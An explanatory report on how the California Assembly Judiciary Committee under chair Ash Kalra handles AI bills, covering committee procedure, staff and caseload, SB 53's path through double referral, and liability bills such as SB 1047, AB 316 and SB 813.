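# The California Assembly Judiciary Committee and AI legislation under Ash Kalra

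## The committee, its chair and why AI bills come to it

The Assembly Judiciary Committee is a standing committee of the California State Assembly, the 80-seat lower house of the state legislature. It examines bills on civil law, which covers who can sue whom, on what grounds, and what a court can order the loser to pay. The Online Archive of California dates the committee to 18 December 1849, the year before California joined the Union, and counts it as the third standing committee the house created. Ash Kalra, a Democrat from San José, has chaired it since 21 November 2023. Since then, most of the state's AI bills that would create a right to sue, a civil penalty, a legal defence or a right at work have come before it.

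### How a bill moves, and what the chair can do to it

A California bill starts in its author's house, the Assembly or the Senate. Assembly bills are labeled AB and Senate bills SB, and the numbers restart with each two-year session, so SB 942 of 2024 is about AI transparency and SB 942 of 2026 is about civil detainees. The house sends the bill to one or more policy committees, which judge its substance. If the bill would cost the state money, it then goes to the Appropriations Committee, which can stop it by holding it. Then the full house votes. A bill that passes goes through the same steps in the other house, and if that house changes the text, the first house has to agree to the changes. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. A new law receives a chapter number in that year's statutes, so legislative staff call the bill "chaptered".

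The California State Assembly's *Assembly Second Reading File* (2026) records the ordinary early progress of AB 2784 of 2026, a minor bill on attorneys that the Judiciary Committee itself wrote. The Assembly first read the bill on 11 March, but no committee could hear it before 11 April. It went to Judiciary on 16 March, and on 8 April the chair sent it back to the floor with the author's amendments. The committee heard it on 14 April, amended it again and passed it by 12 votes to 0. Two days later the Assembly added those amendments to the text. The bill would need 41 votes on the floor.

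The Speaker, who leads the Assembly, appoints the chair and vice chair of every committee under the standing rules, according to Ballotpedia's *Judiciary Committee, California State Assembly*. A chair therefore owes the post to the Speaker and not to the committee's members. The chair's powers are mostly procedural. The chair sets the agenda, recommends a vote to the other members and, through the committee's lawyers, proposes amendments that a bill's author may have to accept to win that recommendation. These powers matter a good deal when the calendar is crowded. Chairs "have significant power to determine which bills live or die", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California Assembly* (2023).

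Two agendas from the spring of 2025 show how crowded the committee's hearings can be. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Agenda* (2025) for 8 April listed eighteen bills for individual hearing and nineteen on "proposed consent", the list that members pass together without debate. AB 621, on deepfake pornography, was on the consent list. Three weeks later, the Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Agenda* (2025) for 29 April listed more than thirty bills. They included AB 853, on AI transparency, and AB 1018, on automated decision systems, alongside bills on groundwater, guardianship and plastic trash bags. Automated decision systems are software whose scores or recommendations assist or replace human judgment in matters such as hiring or housing. Only AB 1064, on AI products for children, and a bill on warning labels for social media had a set time in the afternoon.

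Each bill gets little hearing time. Supporters and opponents may bring two main witnesses each, with about two minutes apiece, and everyone else gives a name, an organisation and a position. Brian Maienschein, Kalra's predecessor, read out the same limits on 18 April 2023, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2023). At the hearing of 30 June 2026, SB 947, on automated decision systems in employment, took thirteen minutes and SB 1159, on AI transparency and governance, took nine, going by the recordings in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary*. The chair can start a hearing without a quorum by running it as a subcommittee, as Kalra did on 22 April 2025, according to a CalMatters transcript.

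A bill can change more before its hearing than during it. The committee's lawyers publish an analysis of each bill before it is heard, and quite often they analyse a version with amendments that have not yet been made, under the heading "As Proposed to be Amended". By then they have usually negotiated the new text with the author's office. At the 2023 hearing Tom Lackey, a Republican presenting a bill on adoptees' birth certificates, opened by thanking a committee lawyer by first name for her work on it.

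### A jurisdiction with no AI in it

The Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Welcome to the Committee on Judiciary* lists the committee's jurisdiction (the subjects on which the Assembly sends it bills) as "family law, product liability, tort liability, Civil Code, and Evidence Code (excluding criminal procedure)". A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, for which the injured person can claim damages. The list doesn't include AI or any other technology, so an AI bill comes to the committee because of the area of law it uses, such as tort liability or the Civil Code.

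AB 331 is an early example, from the year before Kalra's first full season of hearings as chair. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic assemblymember, introduced it in 2023 to regulate "automated decision tools", defined as AI systems built or modified to make, or be a controlling factor in making, decisions that significantly affect someone's life, such as those about hiring, tenancy, loans or prison sentences. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2023), the bill would have required developers and users of these tools to assess them every year for discriminatory effects and run a programme to manage the risk. People subject to a decision would have received notice and could have requested an alternative to a wholly automated decision if one was technically feasible. The bill would also have made it illegal to use a tool that contributed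 to discrimination.

AB 331 also provided two ways to enforce these duties. The state's Civil Rights Department could have fined a company $10,000 per violation for failing to hand over an assessment, with each day of use counting as a new violation. From January 2026, the bill would also have created a private right of action, allowing injured people as well as public prosecutors to sue. A winning plaintiff could have recovered compensatory damages, court orders against the practice, attorney's fees and costs. A company that received notice of a suit for a court order could have ended that claim by fixing the problem within 45 days. Nineteen business associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill. The Privacy Committee's staff named the Judiciary Committee as the bill's next stop.

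Staff listed AB 331 under "Damages and Civil Penalties" in the Assembly Judiciary Committee's *2023 Bill Summary*. A civil penalty is money that a court orders a violator to pay without a criminal conviction. The bill could arguably have gone to Judiciary as a civil-rights bill too, since the committee also hears those. It did not become law, and Bauer-Kahan introduced a successor, AB 2930, the next year. The committee's *2023–2024 Bill Summary* lists AB 2930 under the same heading, along with SB 1047, the contested bill on frontier models (the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models), and SB 942, on AI transparency. The heading also includes bills on avocado oil, wheelchair repair and rat poison.

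By 2025 the AI bills had spread out. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's *2025 Bill Summary* (2025) still has no heading for AI, but at least fourteen bills whose titles point to AI or algorithms appear under seven of its other headings:

| Heading in the 2025 index | Bills on AI or algorithms |
|---|---|
| Attorney General: enforcement and oversight | SB 69 (AI programme in the Attorney General's office) |
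| Civil procedure | AB 316 (defences in AI lawsuits) |
| Antitrust | SB 52, SB 295, SB 384 (algorithms that set rents or prices) |
| Business and consumer protection | AB 853 (AI transparency), SB 11 (AI technology), SB 53 (foundation models and whistleblowers) |
| Damages and civil penalties | AB 1018 and SB 420 (automated decision systems), AB 1064 (AI and children), SB 243 (companion chatbots) |
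| Personal rights | AB 621 (deepfake pornography) |
| Employment rights | SB 7 (automated decision systems at work) |

The index is good evidence of how the committee's staff think about these bills but weaker evidence of why each one came to the committee. Staff compile it after the hearings, and the headings are loose. SB 942, the AI Transparency Act of 2024, appears under damages, while AB 853, the 2025 bill of the same name, appears under consumer protection. Still, the committee clearly tends to classify AI bills by the legal issue they raise, treating a chatbot bill with penalties as a penalties bill and a hiring-software bill as an employment bill.

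### From Stone to Kalra

Three Democrats have chaired the committee in recent years. Mark Stone was already chair in 2017 and remained so in the 2021–22 session. The committee's *2021-2022 Judiciary Bill Summary* lists Maienschein, Kalra and Robert Rivas among the members under him. Maienschein was chair in 2023. Rivas became Speaker that summer and gave the chair to Kalra in November, in his first reshuffle. Maienschein stayed on the committee as a member.

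According to Office of Assemblymember Ash Kalra's *Assemblymember Kalra Named Chair of Judiciary Committee*, Kalra had served on the committee for seven years under its two previous chairs. For the last five of those years, he also chaired the Assembly's Labor and Employment Committee. In his statement on taking the post, he discussed a just legal system, the protection of ordinary consumers and the need to be "vigilant in protecting civil rights", but he did not mention AI.

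Before entering the Assembly in 2016, Kalra was a deputy public defender in Santa Clara County for eleven years. His best-known civil-rights law, the Racial Justice Act of 2020, follows from that work and addresses racial discrimination in criminal convictions and sentences. California Courts' *Ash Kalra* credits him with the act and with a 2022 bill that extended it to people with past convictions. Since February 2025 he has represented the Assembly as a voting member of the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts. He is a former chair of the Legislature's progressive caucus.

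Kalra's labour bills as chair have mostly favoured workers. AB 1109 of 2025 would give workers an evidentiary privilege for what they tell their union representatives, much like the one clients have with lawyers. AB 692 of the same year dealt with employment contracts in restraint of trade. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *June 23 2026 Bill Hearing* (2026) included his AB 1697, an urgency bill on "stay-or-pay" terms, under which a worker who leaves early owes the employer money. His one prominent AI bill, AB 2602 of 2024, also concerns contracts, specifically those that let a studio use a digital replica of a performer.

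Kalra has not always favored more lawsuits, though. In 2024 he wrote AB 2288, one of two bills that revised the Private Attorneys General Act, which lets California workers sue employers for civil penalties on the state's behalf. Employers had complained about the act for years. The American Tort Reform Association, a business group that campaigns against what it regards as excessive litigation, is mostly critical of the state's legislature, but its publication *California* singles out the two bills as an important reform.

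It is not yet settled whether Kalra will keep the chair. His Assembly term ends on 7 December 2026, according to New India Abroad's *Darshana Patel and Ash Kalra advance to November election* (2026). He took 72.1 percent of the vote in the June primary, according to the California Secretary of State's *State Assembly District 25* (2026), and faced the same Republican opponent, Himat Singh Bainiwal, in November. The Speaker decides separately whether a re-elected member keeps a chair, and may take some weeks to do so. When the last new session opened in December 2024, Speaker Robert Rivas did not name his chairs until 27 December, when he reappointed Kalra, according to Office of Speaker Robert Rivas' *Speaker Robert Rivas Announces New Assembly Committee Chair Appointments* (2024).

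### Members and counsel

Democrats outnumbered Republicans nine to three on the committee in 2024, and again in 2025 after Alexandra Macedo, a Republican, joined in April. Seven of the twelve members make a quorum, so the Democrats can conduct business without any Republicans present. The balance appears to have held in 2026. Ballotpedia lists nine Democrats for the 2025–26 session, and twelve members took part in the unanimous vote on AB 2784 in April.

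Diane Dixon, a Republican, was vice chair in 2024 and 2025, and Macedo holds the post now. The Office of Speaker Robert Rivas announced a round of committee changes on 16 January 2026 in *The changes will be effective in the 2025-26 regular session* (2026). The handover was probably one of them, because the Rules Committee welcomed Dixon as a new member ten days later, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Rules* (2026). Macedo is her party's chief whip in the Assembly, according to the Office of the Chief Clerk's *Officers and Leadership of the Assembly* (2026).

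The lawyers who write the analyses have changed less than the politicians. Alison Merrilees has been chief counsel under Stone, Maienschein and now Kalra. Nicholas Liedtke, her deputy, and Manuela Boucher-De La Cadena also worked for the committee under Stone. With Tom Clark and Shiran Zohar, they make up a team of five that was complete by 2023, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Members and Staff* still lists all five. So when a 2026 analysis treats an AI bill much as a 2023 analysis would have, that may be due as much to these lawyers as to the chair.

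### The caseload

The committee has long had a heavy workload. It handled over 350 bills in the 1999–2000 session, according to the Assembly Judiciary Committee's report for that session. In 2023–24 it handled 513, of which 286 became law and the governor vetoed 37. In 2025, the first year of the next session, it handled 306. Of these, 157 had become law and the governor had vetoed 17 when the staff published their latest summary that November.

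Some of the printed totals for bills that died in the committee are wrong. For 2023–24, the summary lists 34 Assembly bills and 4 Senate bills but gives the total as 30. The separate figures for the two houses are more reliable, because with them every column adds up to the number of bills the committee received.

| | 2023–24, Assembly bills | 2023–24, Senate bills | 2025, Assembly bills | 2025, Senate bills |
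|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the committee | 354 | 159 | 195 | 111 |
| Became law (or, for resolutions, adopted) | 169 | 117 | 82 | 75 |
| Vetoed | 21 | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| Died in the committee (for 2025: still there at year's end) | 34 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| Failed in the committee | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Failed or died elsewhere | 129 | 21 | 6 | 2 |
| Still elsewhere in the Legislature | – | – | 82 | 23 |

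"Failed" presumably means that the bill lost a vote. Two bills did in 2023–24, while 38 died in the committee without a vote. Some of those 38 were surely bills that their own authors gave up on, so the total is not a count of Kalra's refusals. Losing a vote was more common in 1999–2000, when it happened to 6 percent of the committee's bills. Another 150 of the 2023–24 bills died elsewhere, in another policy committee, in Appropriations or on the floor.

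## How two committees review one AI bill

Most AI bills that come to the Judiciary Committee also go to the Privacy Committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. In this process, called double referral, the Assembly sends a bill to two policy committees, which review it in turn. The bill has to pass both, and either can ask for changes.

### Who handles what

Unlike the Judiciary Committee, the Privacy Committee is explicitly responsible for AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *2025 Legislative Bill Summary* (2025) describes the committee's jurisdiction as technology in general, plus consumer protection and privacy both online and offline, and groups its bills into eight subjects, including AI. The committee also oversees the state's Department of Technology. An AI bill therefore goes to Privacy because of its subject and to Judiciary because of the area of law it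 uses.

Nineteen of the 27 bills listed under AI in the contents of Privacy's 2025 report also appear in the Assembly Judiciary Committee's index for that year. They are the 14 in the table above plus bills on pricing algorithms (AB 325), copyright in training data (AB 412), workplace surveillance (AB 1221 and AB 1331) and the use of a person's likeness (SB 683). The other eight deal with matters such as data centres' electricity use, police use of AI, and chatbots that pose as licensed health professionals.

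The count of 19 shared bills is based on referrals, not hearings. Privacy's staff list some bills under several subjects, but when they count each bill once, they get 20 on AI out of 90. Still, the 19 shared bills made up about a fifth of the bills sent to Privacy in 2025 and only about 6 percent of those sent to Judiciary, so AI is a much bigger part of Privacy's work.

Bauer-Kahan, Isaac Bryan, Diane Dixon and Alexandra Macedo sat on both committees that year. The four made up a third of Judiciary's twelve members and included two of its three Republicans. Dixon was vice chair of both committees. Kalra did not sit on Privacy, but Buffy Wicks did while also chairing the Appropriations Committee.

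### From referral to the floor

In each house, a Rules Committee decides which policy committees get a bill and in what order. AB 331 went to Privacy first in 2023, while SB 295 of 2025, on algorithms that set prices, went to Judiciary first. The Assembly can later use its Rule 96 to move a bill from one committee to another or to reverse the order.

The first committee can pass a bill as it stands or "as amended". If it passes the bill as amended, the house normally writes the amendments into the bill before the next committee meets, so the second committee works from the amended text. The second committee can make its own changes, and the bill doesn't automatically go back to the first for approval. The author can also amend the bill between hearings without a vote in either committee. SB 295's author did so on 27 June and again on 14 July, according to LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service.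 Judiciary passed the bill 9 to 3 on 1 July, and Privacy passed it 9 to 4 on 16 July.

The committees have little time, particularly for Senate bills, which tend to reach the Assembly around the start of June and have to get through its policy committees in July. That leaves five or six weeks for two analyses, two hearings and any redrafting in between. On 15 July 2025 the Judiciary Committee was due to start at 8.30 a.m. and was still sitting that night. Bauer-Kahan's Privacy Committee had sixteen bills to hear the next day. She opened the hearing by remarking that most people in the room had been together less than 12 hours earlier, according to the July transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

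Some bills go to three policy committees, including AB 1291 of 2025, on ticket sellers. After Privacy amended the bill, Judiciary waived its hearing, meaning it let the bill pass without one. Judiciary's index describes AB 1291 as a bill on licensing and permanent business addresses, while Privacy's describes it as one on proof of purchase, so the amendments had probably removed whatever concerned Judiciary.

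Something similar happened to AB 35, on hydrogen projects. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff recorded that the bill lost its provisions on court review, the part within Judiciary's jurisdiction, while it was in the Natural Resources Committee. A committee can therefore affect a bill without hearing it, because an author who wants to skip a hearing can take out the clauses that require one. The cases don't show how often authors remove clauses for that reason.

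A bill that passes its policy committees must then pass Appropriations, which sets costly bills aside on its "suspense file" and decides on them all in one sitting. SB 69, on the Attorney General's AI programme, passed the policy committees but died in Appropriations. Bills released from the file go to the floor, where any member can propose further changes. AB 1018, on automated decision systems, ended 2025 on the Senate floor's inactive file, which lists bills their authors have put on hold.

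### SB 53: the bill that Judiciary passed

SB 53 of 2025 changed considerably after a committee had voted on it. It was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a law on frontier models, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

For its first six months, SB 53 was a modest bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) describes a spring version with two parts. One would have set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. The other would have protected whistleblowers from punishment for reporting "critical risks" from certain AI models. Developers would also have had to give workers a way to report such risks anonymously. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May.

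On 5 June the Assembly referred the bill to Privacy and then Judiciary, and a week later it reversed the order under Rule 96, according to the official history reproduced in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The history doesn't include a reason, but a plausible one is that Wiener was waiting for the final report of the working group on frontier models that Newsom had set up after the veto. The report came out on 17 June. With Judiciary first, its members could consider the finished parts of the bill while Wiener drafted the rest.

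The Judiciary Committee heard SB 53 on 1 July, and all twelve members voted for it. Nobody had amended the text since the Senate vote, and the agenda still listed the bill as "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". Judiciary was responsible for the whistleblower clauses, even though they were to go into the Labor Code and not the Civil Code. Two weeks later, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection confirmed this division of labour in their hearing analysis, *SB 53* (2025). They wrote that Judiciary had "thoroughly analyzed" those clauses, and they focused on the rest of the bill.

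The unanimous vote is weak evidence that Judiciary's members supported regulating frontier models, because they had not yet seen most of the regulation. The main business lobby, the California Chamber of Commerce, had also taken no position on the earlier version of the bill, the Chamber's Ronak Daylami told the July hearing in Privacy.

### What Wiener added in July

On 8 July, a week after Judiciary's vote, Wiener added the working group's recommendations. Companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would now have to do several new things:

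- publish a safety protocol explaining how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks
- publish a report on those risks with each new model
- report serious safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days.

The whistleblower protections stayed in the bill, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted at the time. They now also covered workers who reported breaches of the new duties, including false statements in a company's published safety documents.

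The July text had strong remedies for a worker who suffered retaliation. The worker would first have to show that the report had probably contributed to the punishment. The company would then have to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. The worker could ask a court for a temporary order while the case went on, and could recover attorney's fees after winning. Judiciary's lawyers specialise in rules like these.

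The amendments also added a civil penalty that only the Attorney General could seek, with the amount left blank. Judiciary routinely handles civil penalties, but it had already finished with the bill, so Privacy's staff negotiated the figures. By August the penalties ranged from up to $10,000 for the mildest violations to $10 million for the worst, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025).

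The Privacy Committee's other amendments limited the duties to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue, required a report to the authorities within 24 hours when an incident put lives at imminent risk, and required yearly outside audits from 2030. Wiener accepted all of them at the hearing on 16 July.

The official history records that day's vote as 9 to 0, but the roll call on LegiScan shows 10 to 0 with five members absent. The second figure is more likely to be right because it accounts for all fifteen members and appears in both the Appropriations analysis and Privacy's own September analysis. Bauer-Kahan had kept the roll open for latecomers after the first seven votes, so the history may have left out a late vote.

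The Appropriations Committee put SB 53 on its suspense file on 20 August. Its staff expected the Department of Justice to need about $2 million a year and eight new posts, and estimated that planning CalCompute would cost $2.5 million. They also noted that the bill did not clearly name an agency to enforce the whistleblower clauses, a more legal than fiscal question that was still open seven weeks after Judiciary's vote. Appropriations passed the bill with amendments on 29 August, by 11 votes to 1.

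### The September rewrite

On 5 September the Assembly amended SB 53 again, this time on the floor, and three days later sent it back to Privacy, but not to Judiciary, under Assembly Rule 77.2. Bauer-Kahan opened the 11 September hearing by explaining that the bill had returned because of substantial floor amendments made after her committee had heard it, according to the September transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

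The new text was weaker in many ways. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for the September hearing lists the changes. The outside audits were gone. The heaviest duties now applied only above $500 million in revenue, and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Incident reports would go to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the Attorney General. The whistleblower clauses had changed too:

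| | Text of 8 July | Text of 5 September, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Employees protected | All employees of a covered developer | Only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Outside firms that work on catastrophic risk | Protected, along with their staff | Not protected |
| Dangers a worker can report | Activities that pose a catastrophic risk | A "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk |
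| What counts as catastrophic | More than 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Who must offer an anonymous channel | Every covered developer | Only those with more than $500 million in revenue |

Most of these changes narrowed the protection, though the lower casualty threshold widened it. Dropping outside firms is probably the most important change. Developers often hire outsiders to test their models, and Privacy's staff pointed out that "red-teamers" (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) and auditors would no longer have any protection under the bill. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, the final text, keeps the restriction to "covered employees". An engineer at one of these companies who finds a danger outside their own job would have to rely on the state's general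 whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

Industry groups and Bauer-Kahan disagreed about whether that general law was enough. The Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote to the committee that SB 53 rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry, that existing state and federal law already covered AI workers, and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective a test. Bauer-Kahan had argued in July that a company can do something dangerous with an AI model without breaking any law, and that a worker who reports it then has no protection. Her argument seems stronger on this point, since the objectors themselves said that current protections are "intentionally tied to actions that are illegal". The two sides were arguing before the Privacy committee about clauses that belonged to Judiciary.

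Nobody mentioned the outside firms at the September hearing, including Wiener when he summarized the amendments. Bauer-Kahan praised the whistleblower protections, which she said had been in the bill from the beginning. Privacy passed the bill by 12 votes to 1. A later California Legislature analysis referred readers to Privacy's September analysis for the full account. Bauer-Kahan presented SB 53 to the Assembly the next day, and it passed by 59 to 7. The Senate agreed to the changes on 13 September by 29 to 8, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

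Four Judiciary members also sat on Privacy and could follow the bill there, and every Judiciary member could vote on it on the floor. But the committee itself voted once, on a version without the penalty, the safety duties or the final whistleblower clauses.

The Privacy Committee had little more control than Judiciary. It got a second hearing, but by then the rewrite had removed the bill's audits and cut its top penalty by 90%. According to Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, the last amendments came out of talks with the governor's administration and other interested parties. A veto the year before gave the administration strong leverage in those talks. The committee heard the result one day before the floor vote and could do little except accept or reject it.

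### Are two reviews worth the time?

The best reason for double referral is that the two committees have different expertise. Privacy's 2025 report lists two policy consultants, and Bauer-Kahan called her staff "a small but mighty team" when discussing the number and complexity of their bills. Their July analysis of SB 53 was 53 pages long even without a full treatment of the whistleblower clauses. They would have struggled to add a proper review of retaliation law, and Judiciary's lawyers would have found it equally hard to judge how a company should set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

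A member who sits on both committees may also vote differently at the second hearing. Macedo voted for SB 53 in Judiciary but declined to vote on the longer version in Privacy two weeks later. She said she wanted the right safeguards in place and hoped to support the bill on the floor.

But each extra hearing takes time out of the same few weeks. Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat on Privacy, complained in July that members had had about a week to absorb the new material. She objected to the timing, not the number of committees. She still voted for the bill, and told Wiener to use the next two months to settle his differences with the opposition. There was even less time in September, and Privacy's staff warned that some groups might not have been able to update their positions.

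Witnesses repeat themselves as well. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, told the Privacy committee in both July and September that Stanford had 300 of the specialised chips needed for AI and Microsoft had 1.8 million. At the second hearing, Dixon said, "Deja vu all over again." Some of this repetition resulted from Rule 77.2 rather than double referral, but Dixon had also voted on the bill in Judiciary.

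The more serious problem is that a bill can change substantially after the first committee reviews it. Sending SB 53 back to Judiciary as well as Privacy would have fixed this in principle, but there were only four days between the bill's return to committee and the floor vote. An earlier deadline for major amendments would probably help more than another hearing.

### SB 53 after enactment

The Privacy Committee has kept the lead on SB 53 since it became law, and on 27 October 2026 it held a hearing on the law's results. That fits the split between the two committees, since Privacy oversees the Department of Technology, one of the agencies with a continuing role. The department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. Judiciary's natural interest is in the yearly summary of whistleblower reports, without names, that the Attorney General must send the Legislature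 from 1 January 2027. The summary should give the first indication of whether workers are using the narrower protections.

Senator Josh Becker and the Attorney General have announced a new frontier AI bill for the session that opens on 7 December 2026. Judiciary has no formal role yet because the bill must first pass the Senate, which took SB 53 until the end of May. If the bill then contains a right to sue, a civil penalty or new whistleblower clauses, the Assembly will probably send it to both committees.

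## Bills on who can be sued or penalised for harm from AI

SB 53 came to the Judiciary Committee because of its whistleblower clauses. Many of the committee's other AI bills would have changed who has to pay when an AI system harms someone, and who receives the money.

A bill on liability for harm from AI raises the questions of who owes a duty and what it requires, who may sue over a breach, what a court can make the defendant pay, and which defences remain. California law already has default answers. Section 1714 of the Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), treats that rule as the starting point for AI too. A person hurt by an AI product can therefore sue for negligence without a new statute, but only after being hurt, and must prove what ordinary care required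 of a company doing something few courts have considered. The main bills tried to spell out the duty in advance, let someone new enforce it, or change the available defences.

| Bill | Who owes the duty | Who could sue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of the largest models | Attorney General | Vetoed |
| AB 2930 (2024) | Developers and users of automated decision tools | Civil Rights Department and public prosecutors | Died in the Senate |
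| AB 1018 (2025–26) | Developers and users of automated decision systems | Attorney General and other public bodies | Died in the Senate |
| AB 316 (2025) | No new duty; removes a defence | Anyone who already could | Enacted |
| AB 325 (2025) | Users and distributors of shared pricing algorithms | Public prosecutors and injured people or businesses | Enacted |
| SB 243 (2025) | Operators of companion chatbots | Injured people | Enacted |
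| AB 1064 (2025) | Operators of companion chatbots | Attorney General, harmed children and their parents | Vetoed |
| SB 813 (2025 text) | No new duty; adds a defence for certified AI | Anyone who already could, with a weaker case | Enacted in 2026 in a different form |
| SB 1119 (2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | Harmed children and their parents, among others | Enacted |

### SB 1047 and the Attorney General

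SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test them and put safeguards in place against "critical harms", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have barred developers from punishing employees who reported violations to the state. Only the Attorney General could have sued. For a first violation, the maximum penalty would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations.

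The bill reached Judiciary on 2 July 2024. Wiener had already accepted changes in the Privacy Committee, according to a CalMatters transcript. One removed the "limited duty exemption", which would have let developers excuse a model from most of the rules by judging it not dangerous.

The Judiciary debate was partly about whether to regulate at all. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified against the bill. He said that peer pressure to do well on safety benchmarks was already working, that nobody had regulated cars in 1900, and that limits based on cost and computing power would force developers to choose between a capable model and a possibly safer one. Damon Connolly, a Democrat, asked whether legislators should wait for a catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, which sponsored the bill, replied that companies had already promised the White House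 they would do this kind of testing. He didn't trust promises alone, noting that Meta had disbanded its responsible-AI team.

Joe Patterson, a Republican, liked the idea of testing but thought the penalties might be "heavy handed" and drive investment away. He also asked why the Attorney General needed a new power if people could already sue under existing law. Wiener answered that ordinary tort law was much broader than his bill and would stay in place, and that the bill added a specific duty to test so that fewer harms would end up in court. He said the Attorney General didn't have the capacity "to run around suing everyone" and would act only in extreme cases. Wiener had also refused to include a licence requirement or strict liability (liability without fault). Patterson said nobody on either side had described the bill to him as light touch.

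Kalra seconded the motion. He had read Wiener's six-page letter responding to criticisms and thought the bill struck "the appropriate balance", according to the CalMatters transcript. The committee passed it with amendments.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He said he objected to which developers the bill made responsible, not to its penalties or the Attorney General's role. He thought a threshold based on cost and computing would miss smaller models used in risky settings and give the public a false sense of security. Two years later, he ordered state agencies to develop their own AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

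### AB 316 and the autonomy defence

AB 316, by Democrat Maggy Krell, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff knew of no defendant who had won with that argument. They cited a Canadian case as an example of an attempt. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount, arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

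The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, said they understood the bill's aim but worried that judges might read it to exclude any evidence about the AI system, even evidence on causation, foreseeability or somebody else's share of the fault. Senate staff replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case and defendants could still rebut it. The final law expressly allows evidence on all three matters. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a supporter, agreed that the bill did not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove. It would have preferred a full liability regime for AI.

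Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that two cleaning products are safe to mix, and the fumes damage her lungs. She sues the shop for negligence. Before 2026, the shop could have argued that the chatbot produced the advice on its own. A court would probably have rejected this argument, as the Canadian tribunal did, but her lawyer would have had to spend time arguing against it.

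AB 316 has barred the shop from making that argument since 1 January 2026. The customer still has to prove that the shop was careless, perhaps because it never tested the chatbot's safety advice, and that the advice caused her injury. The shop can still try to show that it tested the chatbot properly and could not have foreseen the answer, or that she ignored a warning on the bottle. If a jury found her 30 percent at fault, she would recover $70,000, with or without AB 316. The law's immediate effect is modest. It may matter more as companies let AI systems do more without supervision and are more tempted to make the barred argument.

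AB 325, by Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, also extends existing law to AI. It amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust statute, which already prohibits competitors from agreeing on prices. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of such an agreement, or coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. The Cartwright Act already lets injured people and businesses sue for three times their losses, so the bill did not need to create its own right to sue. Newsom signed it in 2025.

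### SB 813: certification in exchange for immunity

Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, was trying to create a defence while Krell was removing one. Under his original plan, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the Attorney General would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications whose developers took "heightened care" to prevent injury. If a product was certified when it caused harm, the certificate would be a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional. If the chatbot in the cleaning products example had been certified, the customer could have recovered nothing even after proving carelessness.

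This approach would give developers a reason to accept outside checks before anyone got hurt, but the Senate staff were sceptical. They wrote that immunity makes injured people absorb losses they didn't cause and weakens the incentive to be careful. They also objected that certifiers would audit their own independence and that the Attorney General could not modify the certifiers' plans. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. The Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which usually take opposite sides on liability bills, both opposed it.

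By June 2025, when the bill was in the Senate Appropriations Committee, the complete defence had become a rebuttable presumption, which a plaintiff could overcome with evidence. The bill went no further that year, so Kalra's committee did not have to decide whether to grant the immunity.

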